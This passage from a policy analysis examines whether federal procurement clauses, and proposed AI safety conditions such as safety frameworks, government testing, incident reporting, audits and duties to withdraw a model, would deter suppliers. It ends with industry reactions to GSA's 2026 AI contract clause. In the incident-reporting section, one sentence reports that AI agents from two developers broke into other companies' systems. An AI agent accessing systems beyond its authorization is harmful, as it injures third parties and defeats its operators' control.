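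GAO found better evidence of participation in four consortia it examined more closely. Nontraditional contractors made up at least 80% of the members of each, and they led about 50% to 60% of the projects awarded from fiscal years 2021 to 2023. But a company can be nontraditional under the statutory test and still have sold to the military for years, so the figures don't measure how many of these firms were new to military sales.

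Spending on other transaction agreements can also rise entirely through existing suppliers. Suppose an Army office buys $100 million of prototypes from a company under a standard contract one year and under one of these agreements the next. Recorded spending on the agreements rises by $100 million, but the number of suppliers stays the same. To measure entry, the department would need to count firms whose first defense award came through such an agreement and compare them with similar firms entering through standard contracts.

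Officials who use the agreements believe they attract new firms. A contracting official at the Space Development Agency, which buys military satellites, told GAO that the agreements had brought in companies that would not otherwise have worked with the agency, partly because the terms were closer to those of commercial contracts. But the agreements can also be faster to award, so the lighter terms may not be the reason a firm enters. Space Force officials said that using one had cut two to three months from an expected five-month selection process.

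The move back to standard contracts could provide a better test, because some nontraditional contractors should drop out at that stage if the clauses deter them. Ten of the 18 weapon programs that GAO examined had switched or planned to switch to FAR contracts after building prototypes. Army officials said that such decisions would depend partly on whether their nontraditional contractors were able and willing to make the change. However, the department does not reliably track these transitions. It listed 48 production contracts as such transitions for fiscal year 2023, but GAO found that only seven were.

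### More money for fewer small suppliers

The number of small businesses with Defense Department contracts fell 43%, from 42,723 in fiscal year 2011 to 24,296 in fiscal year 2020. Spending on small businesses was higher in 2020 than in 2011, even after inflation, and reached $80.5 billion. GAO's *Small Business Contracting* (2021) also found that fewer small businesses were winning work after at least five years without any, with 7,083 doing so in 2016 and 5,526 in 2020. The department's list of clauses for commercial buying was much longer by then than in the 1990s, so the decline is at least consistent with premise 4.

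Budget cuts cannot explain all of the decline in newcomers. Spending on small businesses fell until 2015 but then grew by an average of 7% a year, while the number of newcomers kept falling.

Changes in how the government buys probably explain much of this. Since 2005 the White House budget office has encouraged agencies to combine their purchases of common products and services. The current version of this policy, category management, steers agencies toward large government-wide contracts. A small firm may be unable to supply everything in such a contract, even if its terms are simple. Bill Shear, a GAO director, told Federal News Network that category management limits the number of large competitors too.

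Officials, executives and researchers also blamed the difficulty of working with the department, including delays in selecting winners, granting security clearances and making payments. Some mentioned the new CMMC cybersecurity requirements, which may drive firms out now but came too late to explain a decline that began in 2011. When the interviewer suggested that the rules had not changed much, Shear agreed that the FAR requirements had not and pointed instead to how the department conducts its contracting.

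Mergers also reduce the number of suppliers. Howell and colleagues documented dramatic consolidation among the largest defense contractors in recent decades. Mergers between those companies cannot directly account for the loss of more than 18,000 small suppliers, but a small firm bought by a larger one also drops out of the count of small suppliers.

The number of larger businesses fell by an average of 7.3% a year, compared with 6% for small ones. If fixed compliance costs were the main cause of the decline, small firms should have left faster, because those costs weigh most on them. The figures fit bundled contracts and mergers better. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the department reserves many contracts for small businesses, which may have kept some of them in the market.

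The count also leaves out subcontractors and firms working under other transaction agreements. A company that gave up its standard contracts for either kind of work would look as if it had left. Some of the apparent decline may therefore come from the shift toward other transaction agreements, which also increased spending on them.

### What the reforms of the 1990s achieved

The government's largest relaxation of its purchasing rules came in the 1990s. FASA limited the clauses in commercial contracts and raised the threshold for mandatory cost data from $100,000 to $500,000. It also let the department treat a product as commercial if it was "of a type" sold to the public, even if nobody outside the government had bought that product.

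The Stimson Center's *Acquisition Reform, at a Crossroads* argues that these changes weakened the government's control over prices without making purchasing more efficient. The commercial exemption from certified cost data gives officials less information to challenge a price with. In 2012 the Defense Department asked Congress to narrow the definition because it believed companies were abusing it. Industry leaders replied that a narrower definition would keep companies from working with the department, and the proposal failed.

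The think tank also cites a Pentagon study showing that military contractors paid 73% more cash to shareholders in the 2010s than in the previous decade, while spending less on capital investment and research.

Supporters of the reforms had a different aim. Jacques Gansler, who ran defense purchasing in the late 1990s, argued that checking a supplier's costs ensures that it spends money legitimately but not that it spends it effectively. He also thought such checks were too intrusive for commercial firms whose technology the department needed. Stan Soloway, who worked under him, still defends the reforms and has encouraged the current administration to extend them.

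Neither side has shown what the reforms did to the number of suppliers. Payments to shareholders are weak evidence of whether new firms entered. The reforms came just after the Pentagon cut its budget and urged defense companies to merge, which would have reduced the number of suppliers under any rules. According to research cited by GAO, the number of small businesses new to defense contracting peaked in fiscal years 2004 and 2005. That was a decade after FASA, when defense spending was growing quickly and the list of clauses was getting longer again.

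Nathan's findings partly support the Stimson Center's concern about prices. Contracts subject to the rule on cost data drew more bids and had fewer cost overruns and later changes. Raising the threshold exempts more contracts from a rule that seems to have encouraged competition.

The TINA threshold rose from $2.5 million to $10 million for contracts signed after June 30, 2026, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The $10 Million TINA Threshold Is Now in Effect* (2026). If the rule deters suppliers, noncommercial contracts between those two values should now attract more bidders. Nathan's results suggest they may attract fewer, because contracting officers have lost a reason to seek competing bids. Researchers could test this by comparing these contracts with those above $10 million, where the rule still applies. But they may learn little about outsiders, because the Defense Department's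 nontraditional contractors were already exempt.

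## Whether AI safety conditions resemble the clauses that deter

The five banks left Texas over a condition on how they treated customers everywhere. The texting clause requires so little that it probably drives nobody away. A safety condition could resemble either one, depending on its wording and on how much of the required work frontier developers already do. Premise 5 may therefore hold for only some safety conditions.

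The AI safety conditions that come up most often are a published safety framework, testing by a government body before release, incident reports, notice of changes to a model, an independent audit, and a duty to halt or withdraw a model.

### Proposals to put safety conditions in contracts

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, made the most direct proposal in its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (May 2026). The group wanted the government to check new models from larger developers for their ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons development. Companies would have to pass this review to be eligible for government contracts, according to Reuters' *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* (2026). The letter recommends selecting developers for review, not individual models, because a system's abilities also depend on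 its computing power and the software built around the model.

Congress has already ordered a narrower condition. Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI it acquires, then use the DFARS to make contractors follow it. The framework covers source code, training data and model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbied for the provision, says the framework also covers incident reporting and evaluations of commercial products.

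This condition may take years to reach contracts. Section 1513 required a status update to Congress by June 16, 2026, but sets no deadline for the framework itself, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). The law firm notes that CMMC also began as a provision in an authorization act, for fiscal year 2020, and took effect only in late 2025. The department must also weigh the benefits of new security requirements against how much they could slow AI development.

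The same act creates a team to write guidelines for evaluating models that the department is considering. The guidelines will include requirements for documenting how a model was developed, according to the law firm Freshfields. The General Services Administration's 2026 draft AI clause would also give the government wider authority to test models, Lawfare reported.

None of these proposals would make a published safety framework or an independent audit a condition of a federal contract. But agencies can create conditions without a new law or regulation. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, describes two ways to turn a voluntary safety review into a purchasing rule. An agency can accept bids only from companies that take part, or it can score their bids higher. Tillipman expects the scoring advantage to come first and turn into a requirement later, much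 as the FedRAMP cloud standards began as White House guidance and became a practical requirement for federal sales.

A company can decline a review that only earns extra credit and still win the contract on price or quality, but declining a mandatory review disqualifies it.

### What developers already do or owe

Frontier developers already face legal duties in several places and have made a number of voluntary commitments to the federal government.

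| Source | Status in early December 2026 | Main duties or commitments |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
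| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers since August 2026 | Evaluate the most capable models; report serious incidents |
| Federal testing agreements | Voluntary, with five companies | Government tests before and after release |
| White House model review | Voluntary and unpublished | Early government access to closed models |
| White House accord | Voluntary, with six companies | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee |

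The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the state dates and reporting limits, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) gives the Illinois audit date. New York's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The testing agreements are with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, when the center also renegotiated the two earlier agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then the center had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House was still pressing Meta in June to submit its models.

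The White House review began with a June 2026 executive order, under which a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) stresses that release does not depend on government approval. The administration settled the details in August, and the review covers only closed models, which developers keep on systems they control, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). The White House had still not published the details when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

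The third federal arrangement is an accord that President Trump signed on September 29 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’*). The companies have since agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by December 31. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Trump called the accord "morally binding," but the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

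Voluntary commitments are a weaker baseline than laws, because a company can drop them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the three leading developers have each weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years. If so, these companies value the freedom to change their commitments, and a contract condition would limit that freedom even if it required nothing new at signing.

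The legal requirements that developers already face could also shrink. OpenAI has proposed a federal framework that would override state AI laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal specifies the override far more fully than its methods for measuring risk or its plans for assessment bodies. If Congress overrode the state laws and put little in their place, the same contract condition would add more to a developer's costs than it would today.

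### How much a condition would add

The cost that matters for deterrence is the part a developer would not otherwise bear:

added burden = cost of meeting the condition − cost of the same work the developer would do anyway.

An AI safety condition adds little work when it repeats a duty the developer already has. For example, a developer that has published a safety framework for California can email the same document to a federal agency.

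A government-only variant costs more because the supplier has to run a second process alongside its existing one when an agency wants its own template, its own tests or a shorter deadline. Cloud providers with separate federal and commercial versions already pay such costs. These can be high for a small seller, but they do not grow with the supplier's commercial sales.

A condition on the model itself can cost a developer far more, because it sells essentially the same model to everyone. The invented large firm from earlier has $200 million in federal sales, $20 billion in commercial revenue and a 20% margin, and it earned $39.4 million from federal work after fixed costs. If it releases one major model a year, which adds 10% to its sales, each day of delay to the commercial release costs it about $1.1 million in profit.

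| Invented condition | Cost to the firm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the government's copy by 30 days | $0.3 million | Sells |
| Delay release to all customers by 30 days | $33 million | Sells, $6 million ahead |
| Delay release to all customers by 90 days | $99 million | Refuses, $59 million short |

The firm would accept a general delay of about 36 days. The figures are hypothetical, but they suggest why developers cared about the length of the White House's access window. An earlier draft of the executive order set it at 90 days, and the administration cut it to 30 before the president signed the order. A real access window is less of a burden than the table suggests, because a developer can run its own final tests during the same weeks.

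Section 1513 could have this kind of spillover even though it concerns only AI that the Defense Department buys. If the department requires strong protection for a model's weights, and the developer uses the same weights to serve private customers, guarding only the government's copy would be pointless because a thief could steal another. The developer would have to protect every copy or train a separate model for the department.

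But spillover does not always drive suppliers away. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. According to Tillipman, vendors found it cheaper to build accessibility into their products than to maintain separate federal and commercial lines, and other buyers began asking for the same documentation. A safety condition could work the same way if banks and hospitals also valued the evidence it produced. The developer would then gain a strategic benefit that offset some of the cost.

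### Frameworks and incident reports

A condition requiring developers to publish a safety framework would add very little burden for the largest ones, because California already requires them to publish one and New York soon will. The burden would be greater if the agency also judged the framework's content. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that no current law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. An agency that imposed such a requirement would need a standard for adequacy, which nobody has written.

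In an intermediate version, the developer certifies that it follows its own framework. This adds hardly any paperwork but considerable legal risk, because companies revise and reinterpret their frameworks. If a developer departs from its framework and keeps sending invoices, the government could argue that the certification was false.

Incident reporting is similar. If a federal clause used New York's definition and its 72-hour limit, the developer would mostly just have to send a report it already had to write to one more recipient. If the clause set a 24-hour limit, or covered every malfunction an agency noticed, the developer would need separate staff and procedures to comply.

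Developers also have reason to worry that a detailed federal incident report could help a plaintiff sue them. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). OpenAI now faces a class action over one of these incidents, at the AI platform Hugging Face. The liability comes from the break-in, not from the report. Other laws require reports of the most serious incidents anyway, so a federal condition would add to the risk from reporting mainly if it covered lesser ones.

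### Testing before release and notice of changes

Of the AI safety conditions, government testing has the best evidence from companies' actual behavior. Five companies have signed agreements with CAISI though no law or contract clause required it, so they evidently considered the benefits worth the staff time and loss of secrecy. Within days of the June order, OpenAI promised to give the government early access to its covered models. Sam Altman wrote that the order "gets the balance right."

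Tillipman gives self-interested reasons for this cooperation. The companies could help write the terms, and accepting a voluntary system would help them argue against a mandatory one. They had also just watched Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon and wanted more federal business. If companies submit to testing partly because they want federal sales, the testing is unlikely to drive them out of the federal market.

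However, a company that agrees to a test has not agreed to lose contracts if it fails. The proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation would require developers to pass. The group has not published a passing score, and the federal benchmark for deciding which models need special handling is classified. Tillipman describes the designation that results from that benchmark as a risk label, not a seal of approval, so it would need further work before it could serve as a pass mark.

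A count of suppliers lost to the review would mix exclusion with deterrence. The condition is meant to exclude developers that take the test and fail. It deters a developer that could pass but refuses to take part because it distrusts the process.

Notice of model changes has the least support in existing law. California's SB 53 requires a public report when a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, but no similar requirement covers smaller updates. Developers constantly change their products, including the filters, instructions and software tools around a model. Americans for Responsible Innovation is right in its letter that such changes can affect what a system can do, so it is hard to define "change" in a way that covers the important ones and excludes the rest.

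Having to announce new model versions would be a small burden for a developer, but needing an agency's agreement before each change would be a large one. The agreement requirement would also greatly affect the developer's commercial business if it could not run the old version for the government while updating everyone else. The General Services Administration's clause has its own notice terms, so companies' reactions to them are evidence about one particular wording.

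### Independent audits

The White House accord and the Illinois law both require an outside examination, so a federal audit condition would partly bring forward work that developers already expect to do. But neither settles what an audit involves. Developers have to hire an auditor by December 31, but Stan notes that there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The accord's aim is for auditors to assess whether a company's internal controls work. A federal agency might want something different, such as an opinion on whether a particular model is safe for the agency to use.

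Qualified auditors are also scarce. Americans for Responsible Innovation says that an independent private market for audits does not yet exist, and it wants the government to conduct them until one develops. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the auditors and described a "giant loophole" in the accord. The question is fair, although Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules. If several agencies each approved different auditors, a developer might have to pay for overlapping audits.

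The direct cost of an AI safety audit would probably not deter a frontier developer. The highest FedRAMP cost that GAO recorded was $3.7 million, and a company with billions in revenue could absorb several times that. The auditor's access is likely to be a bigger concern, because checking internal controls would reveal unreleased models, security weaknesses and research plans.

### A duty to halt or withdraw a model

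A contract could require a developer to stop serving a faulty model to the government, or to withdraw it from all customers. Stopping service to the government is an ordinary buyer's remedy. MeriTalk reported that the General Services Administration's draft clause, for example, would let the government suspend its use of a tool until the vendor fixed it. The developer would lose federal sales for a time and might owe some transition costs.

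The second version could affect the whole company. In the invented example, withdrawing all products for 30 days would cost the large firm about $330 million in profit. Even a 12% yearly chance of such an order would cancel the gains from its federal work. A company would also be reluctant to let a dispute with one customer decide whether it could sell to everyone else.

The calculation should include only withdrawals the developer would not make for its own reasons. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the September accord. The EU can restrict a model's access to its market. In June the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, according to Americans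 for Responsible Innovation, which called the result a de facto licensing scheme.

A written rule could even reduce a developer's risk compared with pressure of that kind, because the developer would know what triggers a halt and how to appeal. But this is a reason to pass a law with a clear procedure. A contract clause would add another source of orders while leaving the existing pressure in place.

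The duty also fits open-weight models badly. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot recall the copies, so it could promise to stop providing the model but not to take it off the market.

### The case that safety conditions would still deter

Even if each condition adds little, a developer has to meet all of them at once. It could have to report the same incident to California, New York, the EU and several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. The Section 809 Panel made the same complaint about purchasing clauses, and it is partly valid here. But agencies control most of the added work, which is small if a federal clause accepts reports and frameworks prepared for other authorities. Section 1513 requires the Defense Department to build on existing security frameworks, which should limit duplication for established contractors, although a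 newcomer would still have to learn those frameworks.

A federal condition that repeats a state duty word for word can add a good deal of liability risk while adding almost no work. The maximum New York fine for a first violation is $1 million. Under the False Claims Act, which triples damages, a knowingly false certification on a $200 million contract could in the worst case cost $600 million before penalties, if the whole price counted as a loss. If a developer put the chance of each at one in a thousand, its expected liability would be $600,000 under the federal Act and $1,000 under the state law.

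The risk grows when the standard is vague. The Department of Energy has already issued instructions that treat compliance with the administration's "unbiased AI" principles as "material" to award and payment, which makes a False Claims Act case easier to bring. A safety clause written the same way, with words like "robust" or "adequate," would invite disputes that no company could estimate the cost of in advance. An agency could reduce the problem by requiring specific acts, such as delivering a document or reporting within 72 hours, instead of broad certifications. This would make the liability easier to predict but would not eliminate it.

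Opponents also fear that testing will delay releases while Chinese competitors move ahead, which was the loudest public objection to the draft executive order, according to Tillipman. The objection applies fully to a rule that blocks release to all customers until the government approves the model, but hardly at all to a rule that delays only the government's purchase. A developer that already gives CAISI early access would lose little more time under a contract that required the same test.

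Protecting secrets is a more serious concern for a company whose main asset is its models. Intellectual property was the main sticking point in Bowne's survey of AI companies, so a condition that required developers to hand over weights or training data might well deter them. Evaluators can often test a model without receiving either, by querying it on the developer's own systems. Tillipman acknowledges that concentrating early access in one institution creates its own security risk, and proposes spreading the tests among accredited assessors who follow a published method. Spreading the tests would avoid a single point of failure but give more people access to sensitive material.

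The argument that AI safety conditions would deter suppliers is strongest for companies outside the small group of frontier developers. A startup below New York's revenue threshold has no existing framework to reuse, so it would bear nearly the full cost of complying. It also knows less about what the government wants. The White House shared its review framework only with selected companies (Forlini, 2026), and Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that this secrecy helps the large developers that have read the framework. The White House mostly left out open-source developers. A revenue threshold in the contract clause would protect small developers, and the proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation focuses on larger ones.

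Much of the government's AI comes through cloud platforms, consultants and software companies that build on another firm's model. These resellers may have to certify facts about testing or incidents that only the developer knows. The Department of Energy's clause flows down to subcontractors at every tier, and Tillipman expects contractors to push similar duties onto developers even without a formal flowdown. A developer could therefore face the conditions without ever signing a federal contract, and might respond by forbidding federal use in its terms of sale. Agencies could avoid some of these problems by collecting safety documents directly from the developer once and letting every reseller rely on them.

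Past behavior suggests that large suppliers would argue over these terms before leaving. Tillipman points to CMMC, which industry pressure narrowed and delayed for years, and concludes that contractors "rarely walk away from the customer." This is an expert's judgment about government contractors in general, most of which depend on federal sales more than a frontier developer does. It is therefore weaker evidence that a frontier developer wouldn't refuse the terms than that it would bargain over them.

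### Rating the six conditions

The ratings below are the author's judgment of how the conditions would affect a large developer of closed models that owes the state duties, has a CAISI testing agreement and signed the September accord. They assume the government accepts existing documents and tests where it can. The last column describes the wording most likely to make such a developer refuse.

| Condition | Added cost | Added liability | Spillover | Wording most likely to deter |
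|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Very low | Low if it must only publish, medium if it must certify compliance | Low | The developer certifies that its framework is adequate |
| Government testing before release | Low | Low | Low if only the federal sale waits | No customer may have the model until it passes |
| Incident reporting | Low | Medium | Very low | Very short deadlines for any malfunction |
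| Notice of model changes | Low to medium | Medium | Low | An agency must approve every update |
| Independent audit | Medium until 2028, then low | Medium | Low to medium | Each agency requires its own auditor with full access |
| Duty to halt or withdraw | Low for the government's copy, high for all customers | Medium to high | Very low for the government's copy, very high for all customers | An agency can order withdrawal from the whole market |

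## How AI companies responded to the General Services Administration's AI clause

Those ratings are predictions about mostly hypothetical conditions. The closest to a real test is an AI clause that the General Services Administration (GSA) drafted in 2026 and made mandatory in new contracts on October 19. The clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, is part of GSA's own supplement to the Federal Acquisition Regulation. It is clearly government-unique, suppliers could object to it in two rounds of comments, and a few of its terms resemble safety conditions.

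### How GSA buys AI

GSA sets up contracts that other federal agencies order from. Its best-known program for commercial products is the Multiple Award Schedule, a large group of standing contracts with competing sellers. These contracts typically include the seller's commercial license, plus a standard clause on license terms that conflict with federal law, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, a briefing by the law firm Wiley. The government usually gets the same intellectual property rights as other customers.

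An AI company could therefore sell through the Schedule largely under its own license. The new clause changes that by giving GSA's AI terms precedence over the seller's. Holland & Knight (2026) expected the clause to apply across GSA's government-wide contracts.

### Three versions in seven months

GSA released a draft of the clause on March 6 and planned to add it to the Schedule in a routine update. Suppliers at first had two weeks to comment. After they protested, GSA delayed the update and extended the deadline to April 3.

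GSA published the second version on June 17 in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). It asked for comments before deciding whether to issue a deviation, begin a formal rulemaking or do both. On July 14, GSA held a listening session, which Alston & Bird described as a request for specific and constructive feedback. GSA had received more than 75 comments by early August.

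GSA issued the third version on September 28 as a *class deviation*, which lets an agency use new text across a category of contracts before formal rulemaking. The text remains in effect until GSA withdraws it or completes a rulemaking, which would include another comment period (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contracting officers can also choose to add the clause to existing contracts.

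The table compares the main terms. A large language model (LLM) is an AI that generates text in response to a user's request. Decommissioning costs are what the government spends to remove a system after ending the contract.

| Term | March 6 draft | June 17 draft | Version in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Any contract for AI capabilities | Contracts where an LLM will process government data, with two exceptions | Purchases of LLMs, or of products where an LLM is a material feature, that handle government data |
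| Other companies bound | Every AI provider the contractor uses | Four types of provider, each with its own terms | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Incidental components allowed on conditions | Limits remain, but contractors need not pass them on for fully open models and open-source components |
| Neutral and factual answers | "Commercial efforts" | The contractor must ensure them | "Reasonable efforts" on factual answers |
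| Liability for decommissioning costs | No cap | Cap left blank for the contracting officer | 25% of the affected order |
| Notice of weakened guardrails | Seven days | Seven days | Seven days |
| Suspension of use | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), also alarmed companies and civil liberties groups by proposing a government license to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose." It would have barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the supplier's discretionary policies, but would not have required the supplier to retrain the model. GSA published the draft shortly after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over similar language. The June draft dropped the broad license, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed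 AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

### Precedence over commercial terms

All three versions put the clause above the supplier's own terms wherever the two conflict. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) pointed out that the March draft would have overridden even terms the government had already accepted. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSAR Clause 552.239-7001* (2026) that this contradicted the purpose of the Schedule, which is to buy commercial products on commercial terms. It predicted that suppliers would have to build a separate product for the government. Suppliers that did so would be segregating their government business from their commercial business rather than leaving the government market.

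The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, the contractors' association that counted clauses for commercial buying, has many members that resell other companies' models or build services on them. Its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) warned that these firms would have to promise the government things that their agreements with the model's developer did not let them deliver. A clause can override a contractor's terms with the government, but not its agreement with a developer such as OpenAI or Google.

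GSA's final text keeps the clause's precedence over conflicting company policies and terms of service, including terms that a user accepts by clicking, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Precedence is the clause's most distinctly government-unique feature, so a company that objects to government-unique terms on principle still has its main reason to refuse.

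### Ownership and use of data

The drafts gave the government ownership of everything it put into a model and everything the model produced in response. The suppliers accepted that agencies should control their own information, but objected that the drafts' definitions also covered the suppliers' property.

Under the June draft, the government would own an output even if it drew on the contractor's existing material. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued that a contractor's general methods for writing prompts or organizing documents could become government property simply by appearing in an output. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had raised a similar concern in April, in *Industry Response to Proposed GSAR Clause 552.239-7001* (2026), that the government could claim models a company had adapted from its own technology. TechNet was concerned about logs and usage records,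 which providers use to keep their services reliable.

GSA made large concessions on contractors' own material. The final text excludes the contractor's underlying material from the government's outputs and protects proprietary material developed independently of the contract. The coalition had specifically asked for the second protection. Bowne's survey suggests that the original terms on these points were the most likely to drive AI companies away, and GSA softened them before any company had to decide whether to accept them.

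Another dispute concerned who could look at government data. The March draft allowed human review only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to incidents. TechNet warned that this could prevent staff from fixing faults and investigating security problems. In August the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement asked GSA to say whether human review for safety or abuse was allowed. This matters for safety because developers often need people to look at suspicious conversations flagged by an automated filter. The final clause allows providers of hosting, support, security and similar services to access the data, but only as far as the contract requires.

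### Flowdown and open models

Most of the August complaints Will reported were about who should be responsible for a model that one company builds and another sells. The June draft divided AI suppliers into developers, operators, integrators and service providers, with separate terms for each. A contractor could show it had been careful by passing these terms on or by getting each company to attest that it met them.

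The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement replied that neither method would work because the major model providers offer standard terms that customers cannot negotiate. It suggested that GSA itself negotiate with the frontier developers and publish a list of those whose terms it had accepted. GSA would then do the bargaining instead of small resellers, which have far less influence.

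Suppliers disagreed about who should bear the clause's obligations. The Business Software Alliance's *Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026) asked GSA to limit the clause to LLM developers and leave out companies that build models into other software. Palantir, which offers a platform for other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for models it does not control (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Nvidia argued almost the opposite, saying the obligations should fall on whoever handles the government's data, because the publisher of an open model may never see any of it.

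Nvidia's complaint applied especially to open-weight models, because a contractor can download and run one without any relationship with its publisher. If the clause required terms to flow down to that publisher, the contractor would have no one to sign them and could not use the model. Microsoft and Palantir were also concerned about open models. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, called the flowdown to open-weight developers unworkable (PSC 2026).

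GSA adopted Nvidia's principle, so the clause now flows down only to subcontractors that handle government data. That would seem to exclude a company that only publishes model weights. The prime contractor must use "best efforts" to check its AI subcontractors.

The concession on foreign control is narrower. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026) had objected to the March ban on any foreign component, noting that even American AI companies rely on overseas developers and internationally built open-source components. Under the final text, contractors need not pass the foreign-control terms down for open-source components, or for a model whose architecture, weights, code and data are all published. The exception does not cover models released with only their weights. Many popular downloadable models are of this kind, so contractors may still have to investigate where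 those models came from.

### Liability

The March draft made a contractor liable, without limit, for decommissioning costs if the government ended the contract because the AI system broke the neutrality rules. The June draft capped this liability but let each contracting officer set the percentage, so a bidder could not know the cap in advance. Crowell & Moring welcomed a new requirement for written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination, but the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement complained that the draft did not say how long the contractor would have.

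The final cap of 25% makes this cost fairly easy to estimate. The invented large firm from earlier has $200 million in federal sales and a 20% margin. If each order had a 1% chance of ending this way in a given year, the expected cost would be at most $0.5 million, compared with a federal profit of $40 million. A small firm with only one order can't spread the risk across many orders. If that order is worth $2 million, the cap is $500,000, more than the $400,000 the firm would earn on it at the same 20% margin.

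The cap does not limit liability under the False Claims Act. In April the Business Software Alliance had warned that the clause would increase the risk of such liability, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trade and industry groups warn of risks in GSA’s draft AI procurement* (2026). Clearer duties and "reasonable efforts" standards reduce that risk somewhat, because a contractor is less likely to certify something false if it promised only to try, not to guarantee a result.

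### The "unbiased AI principles"

The neutrality rules came from a July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only models that follow two "unbiased AI principles." Under GSA's March draft, a model must be truthful when a user asks for facts and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. It must also be neutral and nonpartisan, and not manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas." The draft gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example.

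The March draft asked contractors to make "commercial efforts" to meet these principles. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) noted that GSA made the duty stricter in June. Contractors would have to ensure that the model was truthful and neutral.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected that no LLM can be truthful every time, because factual errors are a known limit of the technology. A contractor that promised truthful output would therefore have broken that promise on the first day. Nobody had also defined neutrality in a way that a company could test. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called "ideological dogmas" subjective, and TechNet noted that whether a model counted as neutral could depend on who judged it and which questions they asked.

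This part of the clause also had the greatest potential to affect a company's other customers. A company can store government data separately, but a model's tendency to give neutral or truthful answers depends partly on its training, which affects every customer. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement warned that, read literally, the duty to keep improving a model's accuracy and reducing its bias could force contractors to maintain a government version of each commercial model. In that respect, the principles are more like the Texas law on banks' lending policies than like the texting clause. The comparison is imperfect because the Texas law named particular policies that a bank either had or did not have, whereas a vague neutrality rule lets a company argue that it already complies.

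GSA could not repeal the executive order, but it greatly reduced the clause's requirements. The final text requires "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model to prioritize accuracy and objectivity when users want facts. GSA also removed the language against embedding partisan or ideological judgments.

The procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman responded "Hallelujah" to the changes, which she thought reflected how unworkable the requirement was. But Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that contractors must still hand over documents about testing for the principles on request, and that the government may still assess models for "unsolicited ideological content." Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that officials could use that phrase to exclude a company whose model they disliked.

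This outcome is a partial exception to the rule that suppliers can seldom negotiate terms based on an executive order. An agency may have to address the subject of the order, but it can have considerable freedom over how demanding the wording is. Changing "must ensure" to "reasonable efforts" probably helped suppliers more than deleting many minor clauses would have.

### The terms that bear on safety

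Much of the clause is about data and ownership, but a few of its terms resemble the safety conditions considered earlier, and GSA mostly kept those terms.

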